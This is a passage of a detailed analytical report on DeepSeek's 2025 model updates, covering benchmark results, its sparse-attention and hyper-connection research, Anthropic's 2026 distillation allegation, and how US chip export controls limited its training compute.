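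Gartner analyst Haritha Khandabattu told CNBC that the later models were "credible step changes" in efficiency and capability, but that the market had treated them as "continuation and consolidation". Although Terminus was a minor release, benchmark results support her view that the models improved substantially over the year. Between R1 in January and V3.2 in December, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 93.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 44.6% for R1-0528 to 73.1% for V3.2 in about six months.

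Investors would have cared more about how DeepSeek compared with its American competitors. The table gives DeepSeek's own comparison from December 2025, which used GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Scores are percentages unless marked otherwise.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
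| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 | 99.2 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.1 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 73.1 | – | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 46.4 | – | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2386 | 2701 | 2537 | 2708 |
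| Tokens used on Codeforces, thousands | 42 | 77 | 29 | 22 |

V3.2 was roughly level with GPT-5 and behind Gemini 3 on every test in the table. Its clearest lead over GPT-5, on Terminal Bench, needs some caution because DeepSeek did not use Terminus, a standard testing framework (unrelated to the September update of the same name), for that result. V3.2's thinking mode did not work properly with Terminus, so DeepSeek used a different framework. With Terminus and without thinking, V3.2 scored 39.3%, still above GPT-5's figure.

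Speciale did better in mathematics, where it beat Gemini 3 on both contests in the table. DeepSeek also tested it on the problems from four of the year's most prestigious competitions, and reported scores at gold-medal level in all of them:

| Competition (2025) | Score |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad | 102 of 126 points |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | 492 of 600 points, equivalent to 10th place |
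| ICPC World Finals (university programming) | 10 of 12 problems, equivalent to 2nd place |

The model had no tools or internet access, and DeepSeek kept to the contests' limits on time and number of attempts. But unlike a human contestant, the model generated 500 candidate solutions for each problem in the informatics olympiad. DeepSeek discarded the invalid ones and, because the rules allow 50 submissions per problem, entered the 50 with the longest reasoning. At up to 128,000 tokens per attempt, one problem could have used up to 64 million tokens.

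For the two mathematical olympiads, DeepSeek used a procedure from Math-V2. The model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it, repeating this until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit on revisions. It solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems completely and scored zero on the sixth. These results are impressive for a model whose weights anyone could download, but they show what it could do with a very large computing budget, and few customers would pay for 500 attempts at a single question.

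### The shortcomings DeepSeek listed

DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to the lower training compute that Miller cited. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, since the exam covers many fields and Gemini 3 led V3.2 by more on it than on any of the other knowledge and mathematics tests.

V3.2 also needed more tokens than Gemini 3 to produce answers of similar quality. On Codeforces, it used nearly twice as many and still received a lower rating, while Speciale needed 3.5 times as many to nearly match Gemini 3's rating. During agent tasks, V3.2 repeatedly checked its work and sometimes ran out of context before it finished. Because each answer took more tokens, DeepSeek's low per-token prices somewhat overstated its cost advantage.

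The last weakness on DeepSeek's list was performance on complex tasks. In an experiment on 50 of the artificial tasks DeepSeek had created for training, V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. DeepSeek ran this test to show that its training tasks were hard enough to be useful. V3.2 received more training than V3.2-Exp, including practice on tasks of this kind, so the gap had probably narrowed by December. But V3.2 still trailed the best closed models on most of the public agent tests.

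DeepSeek also wrote that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening because closed models were improving faster. In January 2025, R1 had seemed to show that a small Chinese laboratory had caught up with OpenAI. By December DeepSeek had a much better model, but it was at best level with an American model from August and behind another from November. On this comparison, the updates gave investors little reason to change their view of who was ahead, although the price cuts strengthened DeepSeek's position as a cheap alternative.

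DeepSeek planned to close the knowledge gap by using more compute in the first stage of training, which was hard to do in updates to V3. Gartner called even V4, DeepSeek's next base model, "Iterative, Not Disruptive" in the title of its *First Take* (2026).

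## How DeepSeek got more from limited computing power

Platt told CNBC that compute had been "a large bottleneck" for DeepSeek and that "you can only do so much algorithmic research", according to a reprint in Vietnam Star. Algorithmic research looks for ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, or a better result from the same number. DeepSeek published two substantial pieces of it in the last four months of 2025. In September, it introduced sparse attention with V3.2-Exp, which greatly reduced the computation needed to process long texts. On 31 December, it published a paper on the connections between a model's layers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had also taken a shortcut by training on answers from Anthropic's model Claude.

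### Why long texts are expensive

To predict the next word, a language model has to find the relevant earlier words. A contract may define a term on its first page and use it again on its hundredth, and the model has to connect the two, which it does through attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to score that token's relevance. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values.

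The tenth token in a text needs ten of these comparisons (including one with itself), and the thousandth needs a thousand. A text of L tokens therefore needs 1 + 2 + … + L comparisons, or about L²/2. Doubling the length quadruples the work, from about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text V3.2 can handle, the model makes about 8.2 billion comparisons in every layer.

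Attention requires computation in two phases. During prefilling, the model reads the customer's request, and the computation grows with the square of the request's length, according to *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026). During decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time. It processes all the preceding text for each new token, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of that text. Reasoning models and agents need more computation in both phases because they write long answers and keep adding documents and tool results to the text they must process.

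### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

The idea of comparing each token with only a few earlier ones predates 2025. OpenAI worked on it in 2019 and used it in GPT-3, and Google published similar research in 2020, according to *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs*. The difficulty is choosing which tokens to keep, because a model that drops the wrong ones will miss information it needs, such as a definition on page one.

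DeepSeek added a small component, the "lightning indexer", that makes a quick estimate of relevance before the real attention starts. For the current token t and an earlier token s, *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the score as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

The indexer has several "heads", numbered j, and each makes its own small query q from the current token. Each head multiplies its query by a key k from the earlier token, which all the heads share. Negative results count as zero. The weights w, which also depend on the current token, determine how much each head contributes to the earlier token's score. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores and runs full attention only on those.

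At 128,000 tokens, this means 128,000 × 2,048 comparisons, or about 0.26 billion, about 31 times fewer than 8.2 billion. The advantage shrinks as the text gets shorter. It is about 8 times at 32,000 tokens and disappears below 2,048 tokens, where the model keeps every token.

DeepSeek trained the indexer to reproduce the model's existing attention. It first froze the rest of V3.1-Terminus and ran full attention on 2.1 billion tokens of long text. For each token, it added up the attention scores across the heads and adjusted the indexer until its scores followed the same pattern. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it could adapt to using only part of the text. In this step, the indexer still learned only from the attention scores, and the main model learned only from predicting text.

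Tests by outsiders found no sign that dropping most of the text damaged the model's work on long documents. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than Terminus on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts, and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench. Users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, rated the two models about equally in November 2025. DeepSeek chose which results to cite, but all three tests are public.

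### What sparse attention saved

Total computation falls by less than 31-fold because the indexer still scans every earlier token. Its work grows with the square of the length, as full attention's does, and it repeats the scan at every layer. It needs less computation than full attention because it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. *IndexCache* (2026) puts the computation per operation at roughly a tenth of the main attention's. As an illustration, if each of the 8.2 billion quick comparisons takes a tenth as much computation as a full one, they add the equivalent of 0.82 billion full comparisons to the 0.26 billion that remain. The total of 1.08 billion is only 7.6 times smaller than the original. The rest of the network, which processes each token on its own, needs as much computation as before.

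DeepSeek measured the costs on its own service, which ran on H800 chips, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* gives approximate dollar values, which are consistent with the decoding savings The Decoder reported. The table shows these values alongside The Decoder's figures for prefilling and API prices. Dollar amounts in the table are per million tokens.

| Measure | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Reduction |
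|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparisons in a text of 128,000 tokens | 8.2 billion | 0.26 billion | 31 times |
| Cost of decoding at 128,000 tokens | $2.30 | $0.30 | 7.7 times |
| Cost of decoding at 32,000 tokens | $0.60 | $0.10 | 6 times |
| Cost of prefilling at 128,000 tokens | – | – | about 3.5 times |
| API price, output | $1.68 | $0.42 | 4 times |
| API price, cached input | $0.07 | $0.028 | 2.5 times |
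| API price, other input | $0.56 | $0.28 | 2 times |

(Cached input is text that DeepSeek's servers have already processed for an earlier request. The Decoder put the saving on decoding at 128,000 tokens at six to seven times, and the higher ratio in the table probably comes from rounding.)

For a company short of chips, the decoding figures matter more than the prices. At $2 per chip-hour, a cost of $2.30 per million tokens means one chip generated about 870,000 tokens an hour at the end of a very long text. A cost of $0.30 per million means it generated about 6.7 million. DeepSeek could serve several times as many customers with long documents on the same hardware, or move some of the chips to research.

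DeepSeek first had to do extra training on 943.7 billion tokens to get this saving. V3's original training took 0.18 chip-hours per million tokens in the first stage and about 0.94 in the long-text stage. At those rates, the extra training would have cost between $340,000 and $1.8 million. Decoding at 32,000 tokens became $0.50 cheaper per million tokens, so DeepSeek would have recovered the money after generating between 0.7 and 3.6 trillion tokens at that length. OpenRouter's customers alone ran 7.27 trillion tokens through V3-0324 in 2025. Many of those were probably input, or belonged to shorter texts on which the saving is smaller, but the investment still looks good for a service of DeepSeek's size.

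The price cut is a less reliable guide to efficiency than the measured costs. The listed prices do not vary with length, so short questions got the same 50% to 75% discount as whole books, even though sparse attention barely reduces the cost of answering short questions. DeepSeek may have based the new prices on its average saving, or it may have accepted a thinner margin to attract customers.

Sparse attention probably helped with training too. A model that learns to reason by trial and error has to write a great many long practice answers, and sparse attention greatly reduced the compute needed to write them. DeepSeek named ordinary attention as an obstacle to effective late-stage training and used sparse attention throughout that stage for V3.2. This may partly explain how DeepSeek, with limited compute, could use so much more in the last stage than it had for V3.

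The saving is limited, however, because the indexer does a larger share of the work as the text gets longer. *Latent Sparse Attention* reports a test of one attention layer in GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, at 10 million tokens. The indexer took up 98% of the prefilling time, and sparse attention would have run 58 times faster if the indexer had taken no time. Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid scoring every token. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates such shortcuts by how many of the tokens in DeepSeek's full selection they still find.

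### Manifold-constrained hyper-connections

The 31 December paper on training, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), proposed a new way to pass information between the layers of a model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote it.

A language model is a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to its input, so if the input is x and the result is F(x), the next layer gets x + F(x). This is a residual connection. It lets the original signal pass through the whole stack unchanged, which keeps very deep networks stable during training, and its basic form has stayed the same for about a decade.

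Hyper-connections, which other researchers proposed in 2024, replace the single path with several parallel streams. DeepSeek used four. At each layer, the model learns how to combine the streams into the layer's input, how to distribute the layer's output among them, and how to mix the streams with one another. The mixing helped most in a preliminary test, where it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The streams give the model more room to carry information with hardly any more arithmetic, because the layers themselves stay the same size.

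But the mixing also makes training unstable. Every layer multiplies the streams by another set of learned weights, and small increases compound. DeepSeek's largest test model had 30 blocks with two layers each, so a signal went through 60 rounds of mixing. If each round amplified it by just over 14%, it would emerge about 3,000 times as strong. Xie and colleagues measured peak amplification close to that. The loss of the model with ordinary hyper-connections jumped suddenly around step 12,000 of a 50,000-step run. On a large training run, such a failure can waste weeks of chip time.

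Xie and colleagues solved this by restricting the mixing weights. They arranged the weights in a square table, or matrix, with no negative entries and with every row and column adding up to one. Mathematicians call such a matrix doubly stochastic, and the set of these matrices is the "manifold" in the method's name. With two streams, for example, the model might keep 90% of each and take 10% from the other. Streams with values of 10 and 2 then become 9.2 and 2.8, which still total 12. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so the total should stay the same however many layers the signal passes through.

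To get such a matrix, the model makes all the learned weights positive. It then rescales the columns so that each adds up to one, does the same for the rows, and repeats both steps. DeepSeek stopped after 20 rounds to save time, so a small error remains. The largest amplification across the whole model was about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 before.

DeepSeek tested the new method on models with 3 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, all based on V3's design. At 27 billion, the method lowered the final loss by 0.021 compared with the standard design and improved the score on all eight benchmarks. The average score rose from 53.1 to 57.6, and the largest gains, about seven points, were on tests of reasoning and reading comprehension. The unconstrained version averaged 56.7 despite its instability. Most of the improvement therefore came from the older idea of parallel streams, which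 DeepSeek made stable enough to use.

Four streams also require moving more data in and out of a chip's memory, which can slow training even when the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. DeepSeek rewrote the low-level software to combine steps, and recalculated some intermediate results rather than storing them. With these changes, the method added 6.7% to training time. On V3's first stage, that would have been about 178,000 chip-hours, or $357,000 at $2 an hour. Hyper-connections are therefore worthwhile only if they improve the model enough to justify the extra time.

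The tests were small by commercial standards. The 27-billion-parameter model had 4.14 billion active parameters and learned from 262 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so this model took about one five-hundredth of V3's training compute. The advantage over the standard design shrank slightly as the models grew. Xie and colleagues wrote that larger internal runs supported their findings, but gave no figures from those runs.

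DeepSeek evidently trusted the method, since it used hyper-connections with four streams in both V4 models, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka noted. Outside the company, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *xHC*, described the gains from moving to four streams as large and tried to extend them. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) was more critical. It found that DeepSeek's constraint stabilised training, but that the streams tended to stop mixing, which loses much of the benefit, and that amplification still increased with depth. The paper promotes a competing method, so its comparison deserves some caution, although the finding about amplification is consistent with the small error that DeepSeek itself had reported.

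### Anthropic's accusation of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can save a great deal of compute because the stronger model's developer has already paid to train it, and a company copying it needs only its answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their answers to train the final model.

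On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies used resellers whose networks of accounts hid the traffic among ordinary requests. Anthropic's post cites its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law.

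Most of the alleged traffic was not DeepSeek's. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is less than 1% of the total. It did not divide up the accounts. The DeepSeek requests allegedly had three purposes:

- to collect examples of reasoning, partly by asking Claude to reconstruct the thinking behind a finished answer;
- to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which a developer can use as the reward signal in training;
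- to produce replacement answers to politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, that Chinese censors would accept.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through data attached to the requests, and that it had seen shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these claims. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for chip controls. It used the accusation to argue that Chinese laboratories' progress was no evidence against those controls, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, so its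 allegation supports Anthropic's less than a neutral investigation's findings would.

None of the three Chinese companies had officially responded by the morning of 24 February, according to *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of "Industrial-Scale" Model Theft* (2026).

Even if Anthropic is right about the 150,000 exchanges, they can explain only part of what DeepSeek achieved. If each produced 10,000 tokens of useful text, a generous assumption, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens. That is about 0.01% of the data in V3's first stage of training, far too little to build a base model. The exchanges could still matter in the last stage, where a small number of good examples can change how a model behaves. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks, so 150,000 answers or grades from a leading model would be a sizeable addition. But Anthropic did not date the DeepSeek activity or link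 it to a particular release, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the 2025 updates gained from it.

The savings from sparse attention do not depend on this dispute. DeepSeek published V3.2-Exp's weights and attention code, so anyone with suitable chips can measure how fast the model runs.

### What better methods can replace

Platt underestimated how much DeepSeek could still save on inference. Reducing the computing power needed to decode long texts several-fold has the same effect, for that work, as having several times as many chips. A company that cannot buy more hardware would struggle to achieve this any other way.

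The remark is more accurate about new base models. Sparse attention helps most on long texts, but developers do most of the first stage of training on short ones. Xie and colleagues, for example, used sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that length, full attention makes 8.4 million comparisons, and keeping only the best 2,048 tokens would reduce this to 6.3 million. That saves a quarter of the comparisons, before adding the indexer's own computation, and these comparisons account for little of the total computation at short lengths.

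Hyper-connections can improve the first stage by making a model somewhat better for its size, and DeepSeek's constraint keeps training about as stable as with the standard design. A developer who wants a much larger model still needs a larger run. Training a model with twice V3's active parameters on twice its data would require about four times the compute, or 10.7 million H800 hours instead of 2.664 million. On its model page, DeepSeek called V3.2-Exp an "intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", and it already planned to use more compute on the first stage, so the company seems to have regarded the research as preparation for a larger run.

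DeepSeek also published both methods openly. American laboratories do not disclose how much they use sparse attention, but they are free to use DeepSeek's version, or its hyper-connections, on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

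## How far US chip controls held DeepSeek back

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before Liang founded DeepSeek. Analysts told CNBC that a chip shortage was probably part of the reason DeepSeek released no new base model in 2025. The controls limited what the company could buy, and the largest known American training run of 2025 used about 150 times as much compute as V3. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu released new base models that year despite the controls, and the best-documented of these models took about as much compute as V3.

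### What DeepSeek could lawfully buy

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that reached limits for both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The bureau's measure of processing speed, now called total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824, above the limit of 4,800.

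Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the connection between chips. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The slower connection matters in training, when thousands of chips constantly share results. DeepSeek compensated by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication, which left about 85% of them for calculation.

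The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the controls a year later. It removed the connection limit, so the H800's speed was now enough to require a licence, and it set lower speed limits for chips with high performance per unit of area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The H20 is poor for training a base model but good for running a finished one, because generating each token requires reading the model's active weights from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

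The table gives the main properties of these chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | When companies in China could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Never without a licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | From early 2023 to October 2023 |
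| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | From early 2024 to April 2025, then only with a licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | With a licence, under the policy of January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Never without a licence |

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, the company said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue.

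By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials also urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

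DeepSeek therefore had little chance of buying new Nvidia data-centre chips through normal channels from April 2025 until the end of the year. Washington blocked the sales until the summer, and after that Beijing was the main obstacle.

On 8 December 2025, a week after DeepSeek released V3.2, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at calculations and has better memory. It has more than six times the H20's processing performance, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July.

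The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse them. They now review applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, and the B200 meets neither.

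The policy also limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

### The rules in December 2026

American officials went on to license far more chips than Chinese companies received. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, by 11 May, according to the AP report in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba,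 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The AP named these four because the Pentagon has linked them to the Chinese military, so the list is weak evidence about DeepSeek's position.

China admitted the first H200s only in August 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved deliveries case by case and required companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. That requirement was hard to meet because the January US policy still presumed denial of licenses for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong may have offered a way to satisfy both governments, since it lies outside the mainland but counts as China under US export rules.

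Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even if each chip sold for only $20,000, that revenue would account for 120,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier, or the 600,000 may include chips it had not yet counted as sales.

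On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast.

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

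The threshold for a large amount is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of 32.4 million, so renting the same cluster abroad would now exceed the limit. The 512 H800s it used to train R1 had a combined TPP of 8.1 million, which is within the limit. A company that stayed within the limit would need about 146 days to repeat V3's first stage of training, which took DeepSeek 54 days.

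Data centres that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is less clear whether these arrangements were lawful before. The law firm Morrison Foerster called some of the department's statements on the question contestable.

A new base model on DeepSeek's own hardware would therefore still depend on several approvals. The company could apply for H200s, but Nvidia would have to resume shipments and Beijing would have to allow the chips in. American officials would normally refuse an application for Blackwell chips or for a Chinese-owned data centre outside China. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply such data centres. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the existing restrictions were sufficient.

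Some members of Congress disagree, partly because they doubt the controls are being enforced. On 24 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese firms and that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. DeepSeek may therefore have had more chips than it could lawfully buy.

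### The gap in compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3, the formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

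By December 2025, DeepSeek had trained V3's successors on an extra 1.785 trillion tokens, which took at least 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations. V3.2's last training stage took at least another 0.3 × 10²⁴. That brings the total for V3.2 to at least 4.0 × 10²⁴, about a fifth more than V3's first stage.

The table compares these figures with those for other models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to train AI models. The others come from applying the formula to the model sizes and token counts that the developers published.

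| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 38 | 12 times |
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 | 1.4 times |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 | 0.9 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 500 | about 150 times |
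| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | July 2025 | 4.4 | 1.3 times |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | at least 4.0 | 1.2 times |

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier, yet V3 was the better model. Training methods had improved that much in the meantime, at DeepSeek and elsewhere.

In an extreme case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips and had used far more compute than usual to teach it to reason. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish such figures, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. Amodei's estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train implies that a leading American model of 2024 cost perhaps five to ten times as much as V3. The gap with the best models of late 2025 was probably larger, because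 American companies had been adding chips much faster than DeepSeek could.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's stock, by Patel and colleagues, is around 50,000 Hopper chips, but that number overstates the company's training capacity. It includes 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the rest were all H20s, the whole stock had the processing power of about 24,500 H100s. High-Flyer also had about 10,000 older A100s, bought before the controls, which would bring the total to the equivalent of nearly 28,000 H100s. xAI's cluster for Grok 4 was about seven times as large.

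The estimate also includes chips that Nvidia could never have sold to DeepSeek in China without a licence. DeepSeek may have used the H100s in another country, and Amodei thought it very likely that smugglers had supplied part of the stock. (The later evidence that DeepSeek used restricted Blackwell chips raises the same question about newer hardware.)

Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which works out to about 343 trillion useful operations per second for each chip. At that speed, a stock of 20,000 H800s and H100s would perform about 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or 16 times V3's training compute. A model with twice V3's active parameters and twice its training data would take 10.7 million chip-hours, or 22 days on the same chips. Training on the scale of Grok 4 would take them more than two years.

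If Patel and colleagues were right, DeepSeek could not have matched the largest American training runs in 2025, but it had enough chips to train a considerably larger base model than V3. This calculation is generous because it assumes DeepSeek could connect all 20,000 chips and stop using them for anything else.

The numbers DeepSeek itself has disclosed are much smaller. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. On 1 March 2025, it reported that answering customers' requests had used an average of 1,814 H800s over one day. Training the larger model on V3's cluster alone would have taken about 218 days.

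Earlier that February, DeepSeek had stopped letting API customers add money to their accounts for more than two weeks because it was short of server capacity. This seems odd for a company with an estimated 50,000 Hopper chips that needed fewer than 2,000 to serve all its users. DeepSeek may have reserved most of its chips for research, or High-Flyer may have been using them. The estimate may also be too high, in which case the shortage of compute would explain a good deal more about DeepSeek's 2025.

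### The case that compute explains the missing model

Platt and Miller both told CNBC that DeepSeek was short of compute, and Miller blamed much of the shortage on US restrictions on chip sales, according to the reprint in Vietnam Star. Neither estimated how many chips DeepSeek had. According to the article, limited compute was probably part of the reason DeepSeek had not released a new model, though people often repeat this claim less cautiously.

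Liang had made the same complaint in July 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, when he told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that the company's problem had always been the embargo on advanced chips, never money. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to less efficient models and training methods, and the other half to less efficient use of data. V3 and R1 soon suggested that DeepSeek had closed much of this gap, but a company with more efficient methods still benefits from having more compute.

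DeepSeek's own explanation for V3.2's gaps in knowledge is better evidence about the 2025 models. It attributed the gaps to V3.2's lower training compute, and Miller relied on this in his essay at Tufts. But DeepSeek did not attribute V3.2's other weaknesses to a lack of training compute, and it did not blame the export controls. Most of V3.2's training compute was used in 2024, during V3's first stage. If DeepSeek already had 10,000 H800s then, it chose to use about a fifth of them.

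### What other Chinese laboratories did under the same rules

The chip controls alone probably didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a new base model, because its Chinese competitors released new models despite them. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models in April 2025, and Moonshot and Zhipu released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, also with open weights, in July. Zhipu faced stricter rules than DeepSeek because the Commerce Department had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

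The comparison also supports a more limited version of the compute explanation, in which the controls may have limited the size of Chinese base models without stopping companies from training them. The three models in the table used 0.9 to 1.4 times as much training compute as V3, while American companies had already trained much larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September, was probably an exception. Alibaba reported more than a trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but not how many parameters were active.

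This may have mattered more to DeepSeek than to Moonshot and Zhipu, which had weaker models to replace. V3 was already one of the best open-weight base models, and another of the same size would probably have been only modestly better. DeepSeek could get much of the same improvement by updating V3, at a fraction of the cost.

The three competitors also had advantages that DeepSeek lacked. Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, runs China's largest cloud business and has its own data centres at home and abroad. Zhipu had raised money from several state-backed funds. Moonshot relied heavily on chips outside China, at least by 2026. It expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it lost all its overseas compute, according to Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

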